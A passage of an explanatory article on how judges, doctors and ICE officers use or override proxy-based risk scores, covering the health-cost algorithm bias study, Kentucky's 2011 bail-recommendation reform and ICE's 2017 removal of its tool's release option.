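# Human discretion and proxy-based risk scores: who decides, what an override costs, and who answers for the result

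## What risk scores predict and what is left to the person deciding

A risk score is a number or level that ranks people by the predicted chance of some recorded event. Statistical models compute these scores from administrative data, and courts, child-protection agencies, police forces, health insurers and lenders consult them when making decisions about people. The practice is common in the United States. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a survey that found such tools in every state's criminal justice system. Usually a judge, social worker or doctor sees the score and then decides what to do.

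A speaker in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* broadly described how a large American health system uses risk scores in primary care. Three times a year, a program ranks all of a doctor's patients by their risk of falling ill. The top few percent go straight into a scheme that offers extra help. For roughly the next half, the doctor gets a list of names and ticks the patients she thinks need it. She may know things about a patient that appear in no database, but she may not realize that software of this type commonly predicts what patients will cost rather than how ill they are.

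### Proxies, scores and recommendations

Model builders cannot measure need, danger or creditworthiness directly, so they use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what they want to measure. The *outcome proxy* is the recorded event that a model learns to predict, such as rearrest in place of crime. An *input proxy* is a variable in the model that carries information about something else. For example, use of public services can stand in for poverty. Age can carry information about race, because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, their review of risk tools in criminal courts.

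| Decision | What the decision is about | Outcome proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Flight, and danger to the public before trial | Rearrest or a missed court date |
| Screening calls to a child-abuse hotline | Harm to the child | Placement in foster care |
| Police protection after domestic violence | Further violence | A repeat report to the police |
| Paying for care after a hospital stay | How long this patient needs care | Length of stay of similar past patients |
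| Lending | Whether the borrower will repay | Default on a loan |

Some of these proxies are better than others. A missed court date is close to what a bail judge worries about, and the court itself records it. Rearrest is less reliable because many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends on how many officers work in the area. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies that use missed court dates. Foster-care placement is an even stranger proxy, because it is itself a decision by the child welfare system.

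These scores are also hard to check. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of *selective labels*, in which researchers see outcomes only for some people. They see rearrest only among defendants whom a judge released, and placement only among children whose cases the agency investigated. The decision can also change the outcome. If a high score leads an agency to help a family and the child then stays at home, the high score looks like a mistake.

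A risk score becomes a *recommendation* when a rule attaches an action to it, such as "release if low or moderate". The same scores can support many rules. No amount of data can settle whether a 20% chance of rearrest should count as high risk, or a 45% chance, because the answer depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a preventable crime.

*Discretion* is the decision-maker's authority to choose an action other than the one the score or recommendation points to. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, or a manual change to the score. Overrides usually carry a *cost of departure*, which can be time, written reasons, a supervisor's approval, blame or a risk to the job. Following the recommendation can also give the decision-maker *cover*, which is protection from blame.

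### What discretion is for

One reason to leave the final decision to a person is *private information*, which is whatever the decision-maker knows about a case and the model has no data on. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a physician with a fresh electrocardiogram and a social worker who hears the details of an allegation over the telephone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the model's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded data, and the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information outside the record (signs of remorse, a gang tattoo) and *ε* is noise such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A judge who sees signs of remorse also sees the defendant's demeanour and may be influenced by it. Whether private information improves the prediction is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between judges.

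The other reason is that the decision may have aims that the outcome proxy omits. A sentencing judge ordinarily considers just punishment and deterrence as well as the chance of a new offence. A hotline worker has to consider resources and whether the agency investigated the same family last month. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out that a worker can trust the tool's estimate completely and still properly decide against it.

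A thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, helps separate the two reasons. Suppose a model could predict the outcome proxy perfectly. Nobody's private information could then improve the prediction of rearrest, so any remaining worries would be about the gap between rearrest and what the court cares about. Better models do not narrow that gap, and they may make people more likely to forget it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) cites research on how tools built around a narrow outcome can shift the criteria people use. If that happens, a person is still involved in the decision but gradually stops considering the aim that the proxy omits.

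The gap between the official record and real need also makes it unreliable to grade the person deciding against that record. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are in real need, and the record identifies 120 of them, along with 60 people who are not in need. A reviewer who picks exactly the 200 will disagree with the record on 140 people, the 80 it missed and the 60 it wrongly included. An evaluator who has only the record will count all 140 as her errors and report that she was right 86% of the time. A model that reproduced the record exactly would score 100%, while leaving out 80 people in need and sending help to 60 who do not need it.

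A second reviewer might ignore need and draw lots, picking 120 names from the 180 in the record and 80 from the remaining 820. He would also disagree with the record in 140 cases and score 86%, but on average he would find only about 88 of the 200. He can't be told apart from the reviewer with perfect insight using the record alone. Frequent disagreement with a proxy is therefore evidence of neither good nor bad judgment. People who defend human discretion by pointing to the proxy's flaws tend to overlook that such disagreement doesn't show good judgment.

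An evaluator needs another measure of the same thing. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and then testing it against several others that experts consider reasonable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds a check on how well the model predicts things it should not. The paper starts from the premise that the ideal target is unobservable, and it distinguishes permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for that target, from impermissible ones, such as race or some outcome other than the intended one. A model can pass a test against a permissible proxy and still predict an impermissible one very well.

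### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known case of a proxy going wrong is a commercial program that health systems used to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, analyzed the program using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had information that outsiders almost never get: the program's inputs, scores and objective, and the patients' later health.

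The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical spending for the year, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically selected patients for the scheme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they faced barriers to reaching care and received worse treatment when they got there. The score therefore understated Black patients' need relative to White patients' even though it predicted cost accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair version by replacing healthier White patients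 above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the program only prompted doctors, who saw information from the patient's records and decided for themselves. If discretion corrects for a bad proxy, the correction should appear in this range. The researchers compared the patients who actually entered the program, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size that would have entered under other rules.

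| Who enters the scheme | Share who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random draw among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost, whole sample | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health, whole sample | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' choices raised the Black share of enrolled patients by 0.9 percentage points compared with a random draw. Choosing by predicted health among patients with the same scores would have raised it by 8.6 points. The doctors therefore made about a tenth of the available correction, and the paper's own test (P = 0.83) cannot distinguish even this from chance. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed "a small part" of the bias, which looks generous. The result in the right-hand column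 is worse, because the enrolled patients had no more chronic illness than a random draw would have produced.

The 19.2% may be an unfair measure of the doctors' judgment, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as the practice site and continuous insurance. The doctors may also have chosen patients they thought would make good use of the help, which a count of chronic conditions, itself a proxy, does not measure. The simulations could not test this. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if doctors who pursued other aims well had produced a result so close to a random draw.

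Changing the outcome proxy reduced the disparity far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

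### Four arrangements

"Human discretion with an algorithm" covers a lot of different set-ups. Albright puts them on a spectrum:

1. The person decides with no algorithmic information.
2. The person sees a prediction and nothing more.
3. The person sees a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

One institution can use several of these at once. In the hospital scheme, a rule selected the patients at the very top of the list, while doctors saw information on patients further down and decided for themselves.

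The spectrum is useful mostly for spotting careless comparisons. Research showing that algorithms outperform people compares having no score with full automation, but courts and agencies that intend to keep their staff in charge seldom face that choice. Studies of tools in use compare having no score with having either a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation, often without specifying which. Albright uses bail cases in Kentucky to isolate the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction, and finds that the recommendation itself changes decisions.

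Albright's spectrum leaves out how difficult or risky it is for workers to override a recommendation. Suppose two agencies show their staff a recommendation and leave the final decision to them. In one, a worker can override it with a brief phone call. In the other, a worker who overrides it too often expects to lose her job. Both agencies sit at the same point on the spectrum, but the second is much closer to full automation in practice.

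### Following too much and following too little

People can rely on a tool too much or too little. *Automation bias* means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on the tool's bad advice. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a tool's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

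Much of the work on automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a careful person could in principle check. Complex tasks seem to increase the bias, and having to answer to other people for the decision seems to reduce it. Time pressure is often suspected as a cause, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, reports mixed findings, with people relying more on automation when rushed in some studies and less in others. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which erroneous decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias also occurs with newer AI tools and varies by task, interface and accountability.

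Algorithm aversion is more common in forecasts of human behaviour, where both people and algorithms will inevitably be wrong fairly often. It increases when people see a tool repeat the same mistake, don't understand how it works, or lack control over it, and decreases when they can adjust its output slightly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that the aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, though other studies find that people give more weight to identical advice when it comes from an algorithm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large field trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it.

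Bail, child protection and domestic violence decisions all call for forecasts of behaviour, so aversion to the scores should be more common there than over-reliance, at least while overriding them is easy. The evidence on judges so far leans that way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public. Rates of following incorrect advice were 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples, and rates of rejecting correct advice were 45.1% and 44.4%. But the experiment counted every rejection of correct advice as aversion, including by people who simply trusted their own answer.

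The experimenters also knew the correct answer, which an agency with only an outcome proxy does not. Judged by the proxy, the reviewer with perfect insight in the invented example would look like a clear case of algorithm aversion, with 140 rejections of "correct" advice, while a colleague who copied every error in the record would show no automation bias. A hotline worker who screens out a call with a high foster-care score may distrust the software or may have heard something on the telephone, and the agency cannot tell which from its outcome data.

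## Bail in Kentucky and detention by ICE

A bail judge in Kentucky can override a recommendation by saying a few words on the telephone. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and detains migrants, can also override their software's recommendations, but a supervisor may reverse their decision. In both cases, the government changed the recommendation on a known date, so researchers can compare decisions made just before and just after the change.

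### The checklist and the telephone call

Kentucky has used algorithms to score defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Albright studied the version used from March 2011 to June 2013, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions whose points an officer could add up by hand. The state's pretrial agency had fitted a regression to Kentucky's administrative records to predict rearrest or a missed court date.

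| Answer that adds points | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Warrant for a missed court date, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
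| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Past missed court date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony convictions | 1 |
| Past convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A man with a pending case, an old misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date in that case and a history of drug abuse has 13 points and is a moderate risk. If he also cannot show that he has a job or other support, he has 14 and is a high risk. Some points depend on luck. To confirm an address, the officer had to reach at least five people through the defendant's mobile phone, so a defendant whose friends did not answer gained two points.

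Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and called a judge. Albright listened to eight sample calls that the state had posted on its website. The officer gave the defendant's name and age, the charges, the risk information and an account of the incident from the police report. Judges decided in a few minutes. During the period she studied, judges heard the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the points. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge.

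The judge can have little private information, because she never sees the defendant and hears nearly everything from the police or the officer who filled in the checklist. She does learn what allegedly happened, while the checklist records little about the new charge beyond whether it is a serious felony.

A defendant given money bail must put up cash to leave jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot raise the cash cannot turn to a bondsman. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

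House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade. The legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated.

The statute is worded more strongly than "recommended" suggests. Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is not likely to be a danger. But the court decides whether a defendant fits that description, and the 2014 text requires it to consider the risk assessment along with other factors. A judge who tells the officer "flight risk" is making the finding that the statute leaves to her. For some drug charges, another section, *Pretrial release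 of defendant charged with offense*, also requires a court that refuses release to document the refusal. In general, though, a judge needed only a few spoken words to depart from the recommendation. The Intercept reported in July 2020 that nobody oversees how judges use the scores or penalizes judges for ignoring them.

The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate levels, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4. The legislature made a political choice to cover scores below 14.

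### Frequent overrides and few extra releases

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases and found that the law led to a significant change in bail setting but only a small increase in pretrial release. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% before the law to 67% after it. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. The actual rise was about a ninth of that. The median judge granted release without money to 37% of the defendants for whom the law recommended it, and so overrode the recommendation in almost two-thirds of cases. Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never granted it.

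Bail setting could change a lot without greatly reducing the number of people in jail because many defendants were already paying bail. Before the law, judges released only about a third of defendants without money bail, but 63% got out. When a judge drops the money condition for someone who would have paid, the court records a more lenient decision but the jail population stays the same. Albright finds that release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, four times the rise in actual release. Her sample differs from Stevenson and Doleac's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the extra leniency went to people who would have gone home anyway but no longer had to pay.

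Even the small rise in releases did not last. Stevenson and Doleac report that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level. The Intercept reports a smaller decline, with more than half of the initial gain gone by the start of 2016, but it may be describing a different measure. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. A judge who had followed the recommendation would have seen some of those failures in her own court.

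### How a recommendation gives cover

Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge up for election has more to fear from one mistake than from its opposite. Voters may punish her for releasing someone who then commits a crime, and they may never notice a harmless person in jail. Stevenson and Doleac suggested that a risk score could in theory give "political cover" to a judge who would prefer to be lenient. Albright turns the idea into a model with two expected costs:

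- cost of setting money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of detaining him
- cost of release without money = chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of visible misconduct

She assumes that a judge faces no penalty for setting money bail if the defendant pays it and then commits a crime, because being strict turned out to be right. The judge chooses whichever option carries the smaller penalty.

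Suppose a defendant has a 12% chance of misconduct if the judge releases him without money bail, and a 60% chance of staying in jail if she sets it. She loses 1 unit if he is detained and 10 if there is visible misconduct. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from setting bail and 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 from releasing him, so she sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, she can say she followed the law's recommendation, so her loss from misconduct falls from 10 to 4. Her expected loss from release is now 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, which is less than 0.6, so she releases him even though she thinks he is as dangerous as before.

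With the same numbers, a judge still overrides some recommendations, even though following them would protect her from blame. Before the law, she would set money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct she put above 6%. The recommendation raises that threshold to 15%, so she still sets money bail for a moderate-risk defendant she puts at 20%. The legislature made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so she has no new protection from blame and her threshold for them stays at 6%.

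Albright's model assumes that a bail decision can hurt a judge only by damaging her reputation, and that nobody can tell whether a detention was a mistake. If both were true, a judge would risk almost nothing by detaining people and would set money bail for nearly everyone. Something else must deter her, perhaps her conscience or a crowded jail. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the recommendation reduce the harm to the judge when a released defendant's misconduct becomes visible.

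Albright's evidence that officials think in these terms is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist asked how anyone could release a person whom software had rated high risk. These remarks show that people see how following a recommendation can protect a decision-maker from blame, and how departing from it can expose them to blame. Experiments with mock jurors address more directly whether observers actually blame a decision-maker less for following a recommendation.

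### Separating the recommendation from the score

Kentucky is a good test of what recommendations do because judges could already hear the risk level before recommendations were added in June 2011. If a recommendation only passed on the prediction, adding it should have changed nothing. If it made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, release without money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed flat for high-risk ones.

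Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013 (her main regression has 142,466 observations). She dropped offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that rule would also have changed the mix of defendants. She then made two comparisons.

The *difference-in-differences* analysis compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without requiring money bail. That share rose by about half relative to the high-risk group, and it rose at every score from 0 to 13. The increase was 14.8 percentage points on a base of 60% for defendants with no points, and 10.1 percentage points on a base of 18% for those with 13.

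The *differences-in-discontinuities* comparison is limited to the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are nearly alike but the recommendation stops. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The risk label also changes there, from moderate to high, and defendants just above the cutoff more often have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap in release was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40% on a base of 16%.

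House Bill 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were considering it for the first time. Albright estimates how many there were using a different cutoff, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges who use the label respond to it equally in both periods, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

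She can use that figure to bound the recommendation's effect. If judges used labels in 80% of cases before the law, the full effect of the moderate label at the upper edge is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. At most a fifth of that, 1.6 points, could be part of the 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the edge.

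These bounds are uncertain because they depend on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If the true figure were 50%, the same arithmetic would allow the recommendation's effect to be zero. Albright's other check is in some ways more convincing. She looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. Any judge could already see that these defendants were low risk, so judges learned little from the label "low". Release without money still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from a base of 66%, and that rise is hard to attribute to any new information in the prediction.

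### Behaviour and motive

Albright has good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but court records cannot show why. In the abstract of her April 2025 paper, she writes that the results are consistent with recommendations influencing judges by "reducing their liability". In another version of the abstract, she says only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions", and concludes that algorithms can work through preferences as well as predictions. The more modest wording is easier to defend. A judge might release more people because the recommendation protects her from blame, because she follows the statute, which says "shall order", or because giving a reason on every call is tiresome. All three would produce the same rise in releases.

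Whether the result applies elsewhere depends partly on who makes the recommendation. In Kentucky, it came from an elected legislature. A recommendation from a software vendor or a hospital manager would carry less legal weight and might give decision-makers much less protection from blame.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a rival account, in which judges get no protection from following a recommendation but face an added penalty if they depart from it and the decision turns out badly. Let *a* be the loss from jailing someone who would have behaved, and *b* the loss from releasing someone who misbehaves. With no recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). A recommendation to release adds a penalty *d* to the loss from jailing someone who would have behaved, which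 raises the threshold to (*a* + *d*)/(*a* + *b* + *d*).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, the judge releases people with up to a 9% chance of misconduct. A penalty of 1.5 for wrongly jailing someone against the recommendation raises this threshold to 2.5/12.5, or 20%. Albright instead assumes that the recommendation lowers *b*, the weight the judge gives to visible misconduct. If *b* falls from 10 to 4 and there is no penalty, the threshold is 1/5, which is also 20%. Under either account, a defendant with a 12% chance of misconduct gets money bail before the law and goes free after it, so no number of bail records could show which account is correct.

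McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the penalty could come from institutional pressures, such as audits or public backlash, or from loss aversion. People feel losses more than gains relative to some reference point, and the recommended action may become that point. The institutional explanation fits Kentucky badly, because nobody audits the judges and nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Loss aversion could still contribute. Overall, Albright's version seems to fit Kentucky better, because it depends on misconduct that everyone can see.

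The two papers also imply different answers to whether the effect improves welfare. McLaughlin and Spiess assume a judge who weighs the two mistakes as the public would, so any extra deference wastes her private information. They prove that in some settings giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. Albright's judge is too strict at first because only her lenient mistakes are visible, and cover from a recommendation can move her back towards what the legislature wanted. Which model describes Kentucky depends partly on whether the judges' overrides were good decisions.

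*Algorithmic Assistance* advises withholding recommendations where the algorithm is least sure. Kentucky instead made no recommendation for the highest scores and gave the same recommendation for a defendant with 13 points as for one with none.

The cover explanation does not easily explain why the reform's effect faded. The legislature did not withdraw its recommendation, so a judge in 2015 could point to the law as easily as a judge in 2011. Perhaps judges learned that the law protected them less than they had hoped once a defendant they had released was in the news. Perhaps they had complied at first because the reform was new and people were watching. Albright's study cannot settle why the effect faded, because her data stop in June 2013 and Kentucky switched to a different risk tool the next month.

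Virginia is another hard case. Its legislature appoints judges and decides whether to reappoint them. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders at lowest risk, so that they could be diverted from prison or jail. Judges should have been well protected from blame for diverting these offenders, because the legislature itself had asked for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. But the tool applied only to people for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommended prison or jail, so judges had conflicting official advice and could use it to justify whichever sentence they preferred.

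Interviews can reveal more about judges' motives than court records can. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, concludes that judges in pretrial hearings invoked scores selectively to legitimize punitive decisions. Used this way, scores give judges cover to be strict, whereas Kentucky's legislature hoped to make it safer for them to be lenient. A score without a clear recommendation can be used for either purpose.

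### Overrides and race

Judges had wide discretion over defendants labeled moderate risk. The Intercept cites a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black than when he was white. Stevenson told the magazine that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants but a sign of higher risk for Black ones. If so, an override that required only two words let judges treat people with the same score differently and still record a reason each time.

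Stevenson, however, found that the 2011 law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for regional trends. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned the type of bail rather than who stayed in jail. Geography may also explain some of the pattern in overrides. If judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendation more often, the state as a whole would show more overrides for Black defendants even if no single judge treated two similar people differently. The disparity would still harm Black defendants, but it would call for a different remedy than unequal treatment by individual judges.

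### A tool that stopped recommending release

ICE began using its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. The tool scored each migrant in custody and recommended what to do. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the government meant it to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) puts the number of people in ICE detention at more than 350,000 per year.

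At first the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and cut the rate of referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions ICE made just before June 5 with those it made just after. The method assumes that the people in the two groups were similar, so a sudden change in decisions must come from the software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

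Officers could have offset the change by overriding the tool more often, but they hardly did. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterward, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, although these now covered people whom the tool would previously have recommended for release or referred. Hausman knows of no court in which judges almost never override a recommendation to detain. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule ICE officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

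This makes overriding the tool much more burdensome than it is in Kentucky. A Kentucky judge who says "flight risk" has the final say. An ICE officer who releases someone against the tool's recommendation has to answer to a supervisor, who may reverse the decision, and if the migrant disappears, the officer is accountable for the release. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern. McLaughlin and Spiess's model fits this case well. With the same invented values as before, a penalty of 9 for a release that goes wrong against a recommendation to detain would lower the threshold from 1/11 to 1/20, so the officer would release only people with a 5% chance of misconduct or less.

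The lopsided overrides also suggest that the tool protects officers from blame better for strict decisions than for lenient ones. Even when it recommended release, most officers chose not to rely on it. Politics may have contributed. Koulish and Calvo, in *The Human Factor* (2021), point to the agency's enforcement priorities and the agents' own political preferences.

Hausman cannot say how much of the fall in releases came from the recommendation, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. Officers who detained more people that summer may have believed the new scores. Some of the drop could also come from the cut in referrals, since supervisors looked at fewer cases in which the tool had left the choice open. Albright could isolate the recommendation in Kentucky because the legislature did not change how the score was calculated. The ICE study measures the effect of the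 whole software update, but it does show that the agency could halve releases without taking away any officer's formal authority to release.

Kentucky also acted more openly than ICE. Its legislature passed a bill, so anyone unhappy with the results could blame the people who voted for it. ICE changed its policy by updating an algorithm. Evans and Koulish were the first outsiders to obtain that algorithm, and they published its method in 2020, three years after the update. They concluded that political preferences drove the recommendations, despite the official language of flight risk and public safety. Such an arrangement makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the officer can say that the tool recommended detention and the agency can say that an officer decided every case.

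A lawsuit in New York challenged the agency's half of that defence. The plaintiffs accused ICE's New York field office of running a "no-release policy" under the altered tool (The Intercept, March 2020). They argued that a larger share of the people ICE arrested met its own stated criteria for release than before 2017. If officers had been judging each case, the share released should have risen. This argument does not depend on what any officer was thinking, so it is useful against an agency that keeps a person in the loop.

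It is unclear whether the tool could recommend release again by 2026. Kentucky's rule may change too. Under a draft bill from the Kentucky Legislature (2025), a defendant's charge, as well as his risk, would determine when a judge must release him without money bail.

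## Are judges' overrides better than the score?

Kentucky's judges overrode almost two-thirds of the recommendations to release, but we cannot judge from that rate alone whether they were wrong to. Much of the support for the claim that judges are often wrong came from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared an algorithm with real judges' bail decisions. In the paper's simulation, a court that followed the algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The simulated court also had smaller racial disparities.

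Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a pattern in the judges' mistakes. Judges tended to release risky people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest first. A model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it copied their habits without their inconsistency.

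Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occur improved results, but whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

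Comparisons like these are subject to the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 850 of the same 1,000 defendants, but would disagree about which 850.

| | Defendants | Missed court or were arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 750 | 90 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 100 | 30 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
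| Both detain | 50 | Unknown |

Of the 850 people the judge released, 120 misbehaved, or 14%. The algorithm's rate is unknown, because it would have released the 100 people in the third row, who were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. The algorithm is better than the judge if fewer than 30 of them would have misbehaved, and worse if more than 30 would have.

The judge may have detained these 100 because of something the algorithm had no data on, so they might not have behaved like released people with the same scores. If they had, and such people misbehave 12% of the time, the algorithm would end up with 102 failures and clearly outperform the judge. But if 40 of them would have misbehaved, she was right to detain them. Applying the 12% rate to them assumes that she had no useful private information, which is the point in dispute.

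Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because the court they studied assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Strict judges jailed some people whom lenient judges would have released, and the behavior of similar defendants whom lenient judges did release suggests how those people would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test a range of assumptions.

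### Sixty-two judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used a similar idea to study judges who could already see a score. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score, about 16% of cases.

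The judge reads the scores in a report that also lists the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns the pretrial officer raised. She generally decides from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes. She can override the tool for any reason. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Pretrial officers can also suggest an override if a supervisor approves. They suggested one in 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

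An override can mean that a judge accepts the tool's ranking of defendants but wants to release more of them, or fewer, than the city's rule does. It can also mean that she thinks the ranking is wrong. Only the second tests how well she predicts, so the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, her rival is a rule that releases the 85% with the lowest scores. Her result is

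- difference = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the rule would have released

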